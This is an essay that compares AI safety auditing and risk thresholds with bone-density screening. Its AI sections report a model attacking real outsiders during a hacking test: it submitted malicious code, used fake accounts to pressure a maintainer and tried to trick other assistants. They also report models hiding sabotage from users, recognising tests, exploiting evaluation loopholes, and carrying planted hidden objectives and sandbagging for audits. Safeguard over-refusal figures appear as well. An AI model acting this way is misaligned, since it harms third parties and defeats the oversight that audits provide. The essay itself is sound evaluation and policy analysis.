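Anthropic's tests found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws and write the same code. If so, the alarm was rather like an overdiagnosis, because the researchers had indeed got past the safeguards but an attacker would have gained nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

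On 9 November 2026, Anthropic again released a single underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This spares some legitimate users the side effects of the safeguards, but they have to apply.

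### Side effects of safeguards

The most common side effect of filters is blocking harmless requests. Filters also use computing power. In a January 2025 paper, Anthropic researchers measured both effects for an early set of classifiers. The classifiers increased the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

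Many of these refusals are deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it admits that the classifier it added after the June suspension flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

The filters for biology were stricter still. Anthropic had found in tests that Fable 5 could give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, so at launch it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to an older, less capable model (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In August, two months later, the company rewrote the rules that its classifier follows. The new filter diverted about 85% fewer questions, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable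 5's biology safeguards* (2026). So Anthropic was now willing to let Fable 5 answer roughly 85 of every 100 biology questions that the original filter had diverted, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

Some safeguards affect far fewer people. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's limits on requests about developing advanced AI would affect 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). The limits still caused anger because the model applied them without telling the user. Users who don't know about a restriction may rely on a worse answer when they could have tried another model. Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the limits visible.

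Most people whose requests are blocked suffer less than a patient harmed by a drug, especially when another model answers instead. But unlike patients, who can refuse a prescription, Fable 5's users cannot turn off its filters. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos, but that does little to help a student with a biology question.

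## How often do AI safety audits miss a danger or raise a false alarm?

Researchers can test how well bone density predicts fractures by following patients for years and recording who breaks a bone. Auditors of AI models can seldom check their results this way, because calculating sensitivity (the share of real faults that an audit flags) or specificity (the share of sound models that it clears) requires knowing which models are faulty. If an audit finds nothing and the model causes no trouble, the audit may have been right, or the model may have a fault that nobody has triggered yet.

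Researchers work around this problem by planting faults themselves. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way and give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is. The share of planted faults that the auditors find estimates sensitivity. To estimate specificity, the researchers must also include clean models and count how often the auditors report a fault in one.

### Finding planted faults

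The first auditors in these experiments were people. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. In another experiment that year, auditors who could only send messages to the models and read the replies could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

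People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. The behaviours ranged from the merely odd, such as growing more peppy as a conversation goes on, to ones that would worry a regulator, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on examples of it or on documents describing it. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in all.

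The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model and then listed ten guesses. The audit succeeded if a second AI model judged any of them right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits. The table shows six of the 13 sets.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the planted behaviour |
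|---|---|
| A helper that gave the model many raw texts to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that gave the model many half-written answers to finish | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

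The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools made the agent less successful than it was with chat alone, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some behaviours were also much easier to find than others. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. In one version of a model that was biased against AI regulation, it found the bias in only 1 of 16 audits. Repeating an audit can partly make up for a low success rate. If each audit has a 1 in 16 chance of success, ten audits have a 48% chance of finding the bias at least once, but they would also produce 100 guesses that somebody would have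 to check.

We can't infer from these rates how often a professional audit of a leading model would succeed. A stronger agent might find more faults, but planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, because narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which of their groups is most like a future frontier model, and the rates for those groups differ by a factor of more than two.

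### False leads

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment measures sensitivity but not specificity. Even with clean models included, it would be a poor test of specificity, because the agent always has to name ten behaviours and would presumably name ten for a clean model too. Most of the guesses may be wrong even in a successful audit.

The experiment does show how automated tools can make harmless behaviour look suspicious. Models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating the confessions. Petri held conversations with each model from 106 starting instructions and scored them for how concerning and how bizarre they were. The researchers gave the agent the 50 highest-scoring conversations, so it would receive 50 from any model, however harmless. The British trial of women aged 45 to 54 had the same weakness,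 because it offered treatment to whichever quarter had the lowest bone density.

Most of Petri's starting instructions concerned high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, an idea that agents with chat alone almost never considered. Agents with chat alone found the excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but agents with Petri's conversations found it in only 37. A false lead can therefore cause a miss as well as a false alarm if the auditor has limited time. Petri did help with models that gave in to users who were wrong, raising detection from 17 of 64 audits to 41.

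Agents also misread good evidence. Petri's summaries accurately described one model's rising enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Some apparent false alarms may have been correct. The original Llama model had quirks that the researchers did not remove, so an agent that accurately reported one of them would have been marked wrong under the scoring rules.

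### A hacking test that exposed a real fault

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems during a test of hacking skill. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had run the same challenge 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In ten of those runs, an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Nine of the ten came from Claude Mythos 5's 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

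In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The challenge was to retrieve a protected piece of data, so a model's score would reflect whether it succeeded but not whether it attacked strangers along the way. Staff watching the network raised the alarm. Measuring how often the model misbehaved also took repeated runs. At a rate of 9 in 43, a single run would have shown no misbehavior 79% of the time, and ten runs would have shown none about 10% of the time.

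The alarm could have been false if Mythos 5 believed its targets were simulated. It had described them as "personas" belonging to the test, and a model in a hacking exercise has some reason to expect simulated opponents. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

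It also had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers use. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they lacked the training details that could confirm this.

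Järviniemi and colleagues then wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the problem was more widespread. They ran all eight models without their cyber safeguards and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
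| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

To check these findings, researchers at AISI and Anthropic analysed the original incident separately and compared their conclusions. A few people on each side were allowed to read the complete records, which AISI is also sharing with METR for a third review. Software sorted much of the material, but the researchers read some of it themselves. They warn that a model's reasons for stopping were sometimes mixed or hard to interpret.

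### Why a clean result can mislead

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero in that table, but for different reasons, and neither zero proves the model is safe.

GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, such as not being able to create an account. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have overcome them. OpenAI's two later models attempted delivery in 7% and 32% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think greater capability may be part of the reason. A test that is too hard for a model will clear it whatever its tendencies are. The laboratory trial with beginners had a similar weakness, because its main tasks were too hard for almost everyone. A test can also be too easy to separate dangerous models from the rest, as many sets of biology questions now are.

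Evaluators may also fail to draw out a model's full abilities, which is called poor elicitation. One cause is a tight limit on how much text the model can process, as in AISI's earlier hacking tasks. In the simulated challenges, Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its working text, so its 8% rate of attempted attacks might have been higher in longer runs. AI auditors can also underuse their tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents given a text-continuation tool without the helper left the tool unused in two thirds of their audits.

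Opus 5.5 may have scored zero because it recognised the test. A model may behave better if it suspects it is being tested, whereas knowing about a scan does not change a woman's bone density. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models considered it far more often, and they were also the ones that rarely or never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these models were safer or better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

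Recognition can also produce false alarms, because a model that treats everything around it as fake may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, so the model was not simply doing what the exercise called for. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, which can make a score misleading even when nobody is testing for misconduct.

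Asking the model does not help much. In replays of the July incident, the researchers paused the task and asked seven models whether continuing the attack would harm a real person. Six often answered yes, then attacked anyway when the task resumed. An audit made up of such questions would have cleared them. In separate sabotage tests, AISI compared models' private reasoning with what they told users. When Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, continued sabotage already under way, it hid this from the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two older models. Auditors who read only the answers would miss much of this.

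Even a search for known kinds of misconduct can miss cases if it doesn't cover all the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in July the company examined about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The search had overlooked a set of records that contained a fourth case, from January. Staff found those records in August while gathering material for METR.

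Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to measure the search's sensitivity. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four 1 time in 16. Finding a rare problem also requires a lot of checking. The first scan selected 2.3 million records for every serious incident, although most of these were not false alarms in the usual sense because the scan was looking for internet access, not misconduct.

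### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

AI companies draw on all this evidence when they judge whether their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed "misalignment", a tendency to act against their developers' intentions, across many situations. The conclusion rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

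These weak arguments may fail for the same reason, so together they may not add up to a strong one. If models often recognise when they are being tested, earlier models may have had faults that nobody found, and the tests of current models are less reliable too. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report, saying that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because they believed the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out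 misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Risk can be low even when the tests for it are unreliable. A doctor might reasonably tell a healthy woman of 40 that she is unlikely to break a hip, even if the clinic's scanner is unreliable, because her age alone makes a fracture unlikely. The doctor could not rely on the same scanner when she is 75. If limited capability is the main reason for believing that a model is safe, that reason gets weaker with each more capable model, and the case for safety has to depend more on the tests.

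Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic did not use its power to veto publication or remove passages, but if developers have that power, the public may see favourable audits more often than critical ones.

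METR had much more access to internal data for a second review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers Anthropic's evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July.

Even that degree of access leaves some uncertainty. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels unachievable for now and describe the lowest as the best of current practice.

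### How many released models have a serious hidden fault?

None of these studies estimates the share of released models with a serious hidden fault, which medicine would call the prevalence. Sheshadri and colleagues set the share themselves by planting a fault in every model. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models from two developers, selected partly because of the July incident, in situations designed to encourage misbehavior.

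The prevalence would also depend on the definition of a serious fault. Six of the eight models attempted to deliver malicious code at least once, so counting any attempt would give a prevalence of 75%. Counting only the two models that attempted it in more than a tenth of runs would give 25%. The WHO group faced a similar choice when it picked a T-score of −2.5, but it had population surveys of bone density and fracture rates to guide it.

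A random sample of released models and an agreed definition would still not be enough, because the audits make mistakes. Epidemiologists correct for an imperfect test with this formula:

actual share with the fault = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose auditors examined a random sample of models and flagged 10% of them. The table shows the share that would actually have a fault at two sensitivities from the planted-fault experiment, 58% for the best tool and 22% for the hardest models. The specificity values are invented because the experiment did not measure specificity.

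| Specificity | Actual share if sensitivity is 58% | Actual share if sensitivity is 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16% | 43% |
| 95% | 9% | 29% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% |

The same audit results could mean that no model has the fault or that more than two in five do. The false-alarm rate makes a large difference because most models in the sample may be sound, so even a low rate could account for many of the flags. Experiments that include sound models would therefore narrow this range more than another experiment that includes only models with planted faults.

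The uncertainty also affects how much a developer can learn from passing an audit. If 10% of models had a serious fault and specificity was 95%, a clean result would lower a model's chance of having one to about 5% at the higher sensitivity and 8% at the lower. A clean result on the hypothetical bone test cut a man's chance of osteoporosis by almost nine tenths.

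## How well do risk factors pick out who, or what, should be tested?

Doctors can withhold scans from low-risk people only if they can identify them. Like a test, their method of judging risk can err in two ways, by sending people for scans they don't need or by turning away people who would have benefited. The second mistake is harder to notice because nobody scans the people who were turned away. Regulators who exempt an AI system from testing face the same problem.

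### Why most fractures happen above −2.5

Most people who have a fragility fracture do not have osteoporosis. The counts in *Deterioration of Cortical and Trabecular Microstructure Identifies Women With Osteopenia or Normal* (Chapurlat, Bui and colleagues, 2019) show why. The study followed 561 postmenopausal women in Lyon, with an average age of 68, for eight years.

| Bone density at the start | Women | Women who had a fracture | Share of the group | Share of all fracture patients |
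|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoporosis | 38 | 14 | 37% | 13% |
| Osteopenia | 347 | 67 | 19% | 63% |
| Normal | 176 | 25 | 14% | 24% |

Women with osteoporosis were about 2.1 times as likely to break a bone as women without it. But there were 13.8 times as many women without it, so they had about 6.6 times as many fractures (13.8 ÷ 2.1). Chapurlat and colleagues compare this to strokes, most of which happen to the many people with moderately raised blood pressure rather than the few with very high pressure.

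With a more generous cutoff of −1, doctors would have identified 76% of the women who broke a bone, but they would have flagged 69% of all the women.

The French figures probably exaggerate the pattern because the researchers measured density only at the femoral neck, and some of the women may have had osteoporosis in the spine. *High prevalence of secondary factors for bone fragility in patients* found osteoporosis in a larger share, 28%, of 709 men and women who came to a Dutch hospital with a recent fracture. Another 55% had osteopenia, and 17% had normal density. The study included relatively few people with broken hips, who tend to have lower density. Even so, correcting for these limitations seems unlikely to reverse the pattern.

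### Risk tools in women under 65

Bone density fails to predict many fractures, and doctors scan younger women only if their risk seems high, so the tools for estimating risk are important. But they perform poorly in younger women.

The US Preventive Services Task Force reviewed a study of American women aged 50 to 64 that used a FRAX cutoff of 9.3%, the ten-year risk of a major fracture for a white woman of 65 with no risk factors. The cutoff caught 26% of the women who went on to have a major fracture and cleared 83% of the rest. RheumNow describes a study that followed nearly 67,200 younger postmenopausal women for ten years, during which about 8% had a major fracture. At that rate, FRAX would flag 178 of every 1,000 women, and 22 of them would have a major fracture. So would 61 of the women it cleared. The risk would be 12% for flagged women and 7% for cleared women. Picking 178 women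 at random would catch about 15 of the fractures.

*Do Additional Clinical Risk Factors Improve the Performance of Fracture Risk Assessment* gives FRAX a score of about 0.56 in this age group, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers in the RheumNow report advise against routinely using the American version of FRAX to decide which younger women to scan.

Other tools are used to identify low bone density, which is easier than predicting fractures. *Identifying Younger Postmenopausal Women With Osteoporosis Using USPSTF-Recommended Osteoporosis Risk Assessment Tools* (Zheng, Bui and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on 6,067 women aged 50 to 64 who had had a DXA scan. The tools were OST, ORAI and the Osteoporosis Index of Risk (OSIRIS), which uses the same factors as ORAI plus earlier fractures. The scans showed that 14.1% of the women had osteoporosis at the hip or lower spine.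 The table applies the study's sensitivities and specificities to 1,000 such women, of whom 141 would have osteoporosis.

| Tool and cutoff | Cases found | Cases missed | Scans of women without osteoporosis | Chance that a cleared woman has osteoporosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSIRIS below 1 | 53 | 88 | 96 | 10% |
| ORAI above 8 | 75 | 66 | 177 | 9% |
| OST below 2 (usual cutoff) | 88 | 53 | 271 | 8% |
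| OST below 7 | 135 | 6 | 705 | 4% |

Asking about oestrogen and earlier fractures as well as age and weight hardly improved the choice of whom to scan. It mostly led to fewer needless scans but more missed cases. OST can find almost every case if doctors raise its cutoff to 7, but they would then scan 840 of the 1,000 women, only 160 fewer than if they scanned everyone.

All three tools were better at finding osteoporosis in the femoral neck alone, the site they were designed for. Doctors diagnose from the lowest score at several sites, so the weaker results are closer to what patients would experience.

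The misses also add up from one step to the next. If a fifth of fractures happen to women with osteoporosis, and OST finds 62% of those women, scans guided by OST would find osteoporosis in about one in eight of the women who will break a bone. The true figure may be higher, since the women most likely to break a bone may be the easiest for OST to identify.

These results are not a good argument for scanning every woman under 65. A woman whom OST misses goes without a scan, but no trial has shown that scanning women her age prevents fractures. The results do weaken the claim that doctors can reliably tell which younger women need a scan.

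### Should the calculator ask about race?

The American version of FRAX has separate settings for white, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The US Preventive Services Task Force notes that a white patient always gets the highest estimate of fracture risk if everything else is equal. Because the treatment cutoffs are the same for everyone, doctors may offer a drug to a white woman but not to a Black woman with the same age, bone density and medical history.

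In 2024 a group of specialists recommended removing race from the FRAX calculation. The American Society for Bone and Mineral Research's *Task Force Report Identifies Lack of Diversity in Research Data* (2024) explains that FRAX relies mainly on data from older white women and may hide the risk in other patients. The International Osteoporosis Foundation (2024) replied that the adjustment reflects a real difference, because hip fractures are up to 70% less common among Black Americans than among white women. It argued that removing race would make FRAX at least as inaccurate as ignoring earlier fractures would, and would lead some patients to take drugs they did not need. Members of the FRAX team helped write the reply.

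The foundation has the stronger argument about the average accuracy of the estimates, although the race-specific fracture rates come from studies that are 30 to 40 years old. But accurate estimates are not enough to decide who should get treatment. The American society also reports that Black women are more likely than others to die or become disabled after breaking a hip. If so, a 3% chance of a hip fracture carries a greater risk of death or disability for a Black woman than for a white one, and a cutoff based only on the chance of a fracture does not account for this.

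### Training compute as a risk factor

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, examines whether training compute is any better at picking out dangerous AI systems. Its criteria for an indicator include when people can know it, how easily they can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it.

Compute is useful as an early risk factor because developers can estimate it before training starts and prepare for the rules. The methods for counting it are also fairly well established. Outsiders could check the count if companies that run data centres cooperated, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to verify the figures.

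The criticisms in the California report concern the link between compute and danger:

- Different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold chosen for chatbots may not suit models that design proteins.
- Training methods improve quickly, and lawmakers would have to keep changing the threshold.
- Compute does not show who uses a model, how many people use it or what they use it for.
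- Developers increasingly improve a model's answers by using more compute when it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no threshold law that attaches a duty to this kind of compute.
- Developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. The small model can gain abilities that its own training compute would not suggest.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone. If lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an easy first filter to find systems that deserve a closer look.

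Researchers had been arguing about compute thresholds for some time. In public comments on a draft of the California report, some people called the thresholds necessary and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly, but everyone who discussed them saw serious flaws. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends them because they spare developers of low-risk models the cost of compliance and allow risk assessment before training begins. Brundage and colleagues add that a crude measure is often easier to administer and explain, and that companies can predict whether it will apply to them.

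These are good reasons to start with compute, but a first filter also has to miss very few dangerous systems, because nobody looks again at the ones it clears. Flagging too many is less serious, because a regulator can quickly exempt a large but harmless model from further testing. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving technically knowledgeable officials the power to do so. A compute threshold should work well for dangers that appear only in the largest general-purpose models, but it will work badly for any that small models can also pose.

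### Five other indicators

Regulators can also look at what a model can do, what data its developer trained it on, whether anyone can download it, how many people use it, and what they use it for.

| Indicator | When it becomes known | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Small, specialised or distilled models |
| Measured capability | After testing | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
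| Number of users | After release | Severe misuse by a single person |
| Open release | At or before release | Dangerous models that stay closed |
| Kind of training data | Before training | Dangers that arise from ordinary data |
| Field of use | When somebody puts the system to use | Misuse outside the listed fields |

Measured capability is the risk factor closest to the danger, but measuring it requires a test. Companies also disagree on how much capability is too much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares their definitions for biological weapons and finds that they agree more about help with known weapons than with new ones. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for each but does not specify in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed it. Read literally, the company's wording about new weapons covers significant help that "many models already" give,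 so it can't separate the most dangerous models from the rest.

The number of users shows how many people a fault could affect. The EU already applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. But an AI model's user count isn't known until after release, so it can't guide testing before then, and the developer of a downloadable model may never know it.

Open release matters because developers cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. Users can also retrain it, which may restore abilities that the developer had restricted, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). But open release is a poor indicator by itself, since most models on Hugging Face are modified copies of others.

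Training data can reveal specialised dangers. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that crossing any one of several thresholds should qualify a model for an audit, because a narrow model may be dangerous even if it does badly on general tests. Those thresholds are hard to set. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds that developers and policymakers have not settled which abilities of biological models create the greatest risk.

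The EU classifies AI systems as high-risk by their field of use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers and the Commission drew up the risk classes from an abstract assessment. The Commission can add a use if it poses at least as much risk as those already listed, so any mistake lawmakers made in the original list will also affect later additions.

Bommasani and colleagues also advised against the usual thresholds based on company size, because small developers such as DeepSeek can make very influential models. California's law nevertheless has a revenue threshold. An earlier New York rule on AI let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and compliance was very low.

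### Harms that a frontier threshold misses

Some harmful systems are too small for a compute threshold, and others are dangerous for reasons unrelated to their size.

Specialised biology models are the most worrying case. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model that works with proteins, should come under the EU's strictest rules. ESM3 and similar tools have many uses, but they don't communicate in human language, so they can fall outside the Commission's definition of a general-purpose model however capable they are. The abilities that make these models worrying also help researchers develop medicines, and a rule that covered every biology model would burden a lot of useful work.

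The EU's training-compute threshold also misses small general-purpose models. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns about models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), many of which can run on cheap hardware. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would use 2.7 × 10^24 operations (FLOP), about a quarter of the threshold. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports a marked rise in attacks since September, as criminals combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Some of these attacks may therefore have involved models above the threshold.

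Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, harm users in a different way. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI, one of the best-known providers, faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its chatbots. The lawsuits do not prove that the chatbots caused the deaths. But the risk plausibly depends on the user's age and state of mind and on the product's design, and training compute does not measure any of these.

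"Nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. They work as their makers intend and do not require a leading model.

Not all of these cases are failures of the compute threshold, because lawmakers wrote it mainly with catastrophes in mind. The EU deals with some other harms through its rules on uses. But the cases do show that a model below the threshold may not be low-risk, although it is less likely to pose the risks the threshold is for.

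### Can incident records test the risk classes?

Researchers could check the indicators against real harms, much as they compare FRAX scores with later fractures. They have plenty of records to work with. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. The monitor also recorded 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm.

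No published study appears to have counted how many serious harms come from models below the legal thresholds for training compute. Two recent projects come close, but neither sorts incidents by the training compute of the model involved. *RiskNet* (2026) labels incidents from news reports with one of four risk levels based on the EU AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged records from three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, and compared incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed about their risks.

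Even that count would not be enough to show whether the risk classes were wrong. If 80% of incidents came from systems in the lower risk classes, the classes could be wrong, or the lower classes could just contain far more systems, as with the women in Lyon. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how many systems each class contains and how much people use them, but the databases record only the harms.

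They also record some harms better than others. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main limits of this kind of research. A journalist is more likely to write about a famous chatbot than about an obscure program that ranks job applicants. Records of past incidents also cannot show whether a threshold will catch a kind of catastrophe that has not happened yet.

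### When is a large low-risk group worth testing?

Even when most of the harm comes from the low-risk group, testing the whole group may not be worthwhile, because the value of testing one more person or system depends on the chance that it has the problem, not on the total number of cases in its group. Suppose ten of 1,000 small models and five of ten large models are dangerous. The small models account for two thirds of the dangerous ones, but each large model is 50 times as likely to be dangerous.

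Testing the larger group makes more sense if a further indicator can separate out the people at higher risk. Chapurlat and colleagues used a detailed wrist scan that measures damage to the bone's structure. Among the 523 women in Lyon without osteoporosis, their score flagged about 119, and 30% of those broke a bone within eight years, compared with 14% of the others. FRAX, at the usual 20% cutoff for treatment, identified only four of the 92 who broke a bone. The result is promising, but at least one of the researchers had ties to the company whose software produces the score, and the study did not test whether treating the flagged women would prevent fractures.

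A test can also be justified when the chance of harm is low, if the harm would be extreme. This is the best argument for testing some specialised biology models. There are far fewer of them than small models in general, and their training data can help to identify them.

When many people each face a small risk, a measure that needs no test may do more good than testing. For example, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends exercise, which requires no bone scan, to prevent falls in people aged 65 and over who are at increased risk of falling. Such measures still have to work, and the Task Force's draft advice is against vitamin D for preventing fractures in older people without osteoporosis or earlier fractures, even though the pills are cheap and easy to take.

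Several of the AI harms are better addressed without testing individual models first. Regulators would learn nothing new from evaluating a nudification app, and the EU has banned such apps since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companion services could limit what they offer to minors without first proving that a particular model is dangerous. The British cyber agency says that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen, whichever model the attackers used.

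Bommasani and colleagues recommend another measure of this kind, a government system for reporting harms after release. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and users could choose to. Developers would have little to do until something went wrong, so the system could cover many more models than an audit programme. It would also give regulators some of the evidence they lack about which kinds of AI system cause harm. But some incidents would go unreported, because compliance is often low even when reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines.

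## Does the case for withholding tests carry over to AI systems?

A low chance of danger is not enough reason for a regulator to leave a model untested, because the decision also depends on what the test costs, how often it is wrong and what happens when somebody acts on the result. Doctors who suspect a disease face the same choice. They can leave the patient alone, test and follow the result, or treat without testing.

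*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease at which the best choice changes. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worth doing only between the two thresholds.

The method also applies outside medicine. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder (2025) trace part of it to an 1884 calculation of the profit from forecasting tornadoes. A regulator can apply it to AI by treating a dangerous model as the disease and safeguards as the drug.

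### Deriving the two thresholds

The calculation uses six quantities:

- p is the prior probability that a model is dangerous, before anyone tests it.
- B is the benefit of putting safeguards on a dangerous model.
- H is the harm of putting them on a harmless one, through blocked requests or delay.
- T is the cost of the test.
- Se and Sp are the test's sensitivity and specificity.

Doing nothing counts as zero. Testing does good when it catches a dangerous model, does harm when it flags a harmless one, and costs T every time:

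value of testing = p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H − T

Safeguards on every model, without a test, reach all the dangerous ones and burden all the harmless ones:

value of acting without a test = p × B − (1 − p) × H

The testing threshold is the value of p at which testing is worth exactly zero. The treatment threshold is the value of p at which testing and acting without a test are worth the same:

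testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + T] ÷ [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

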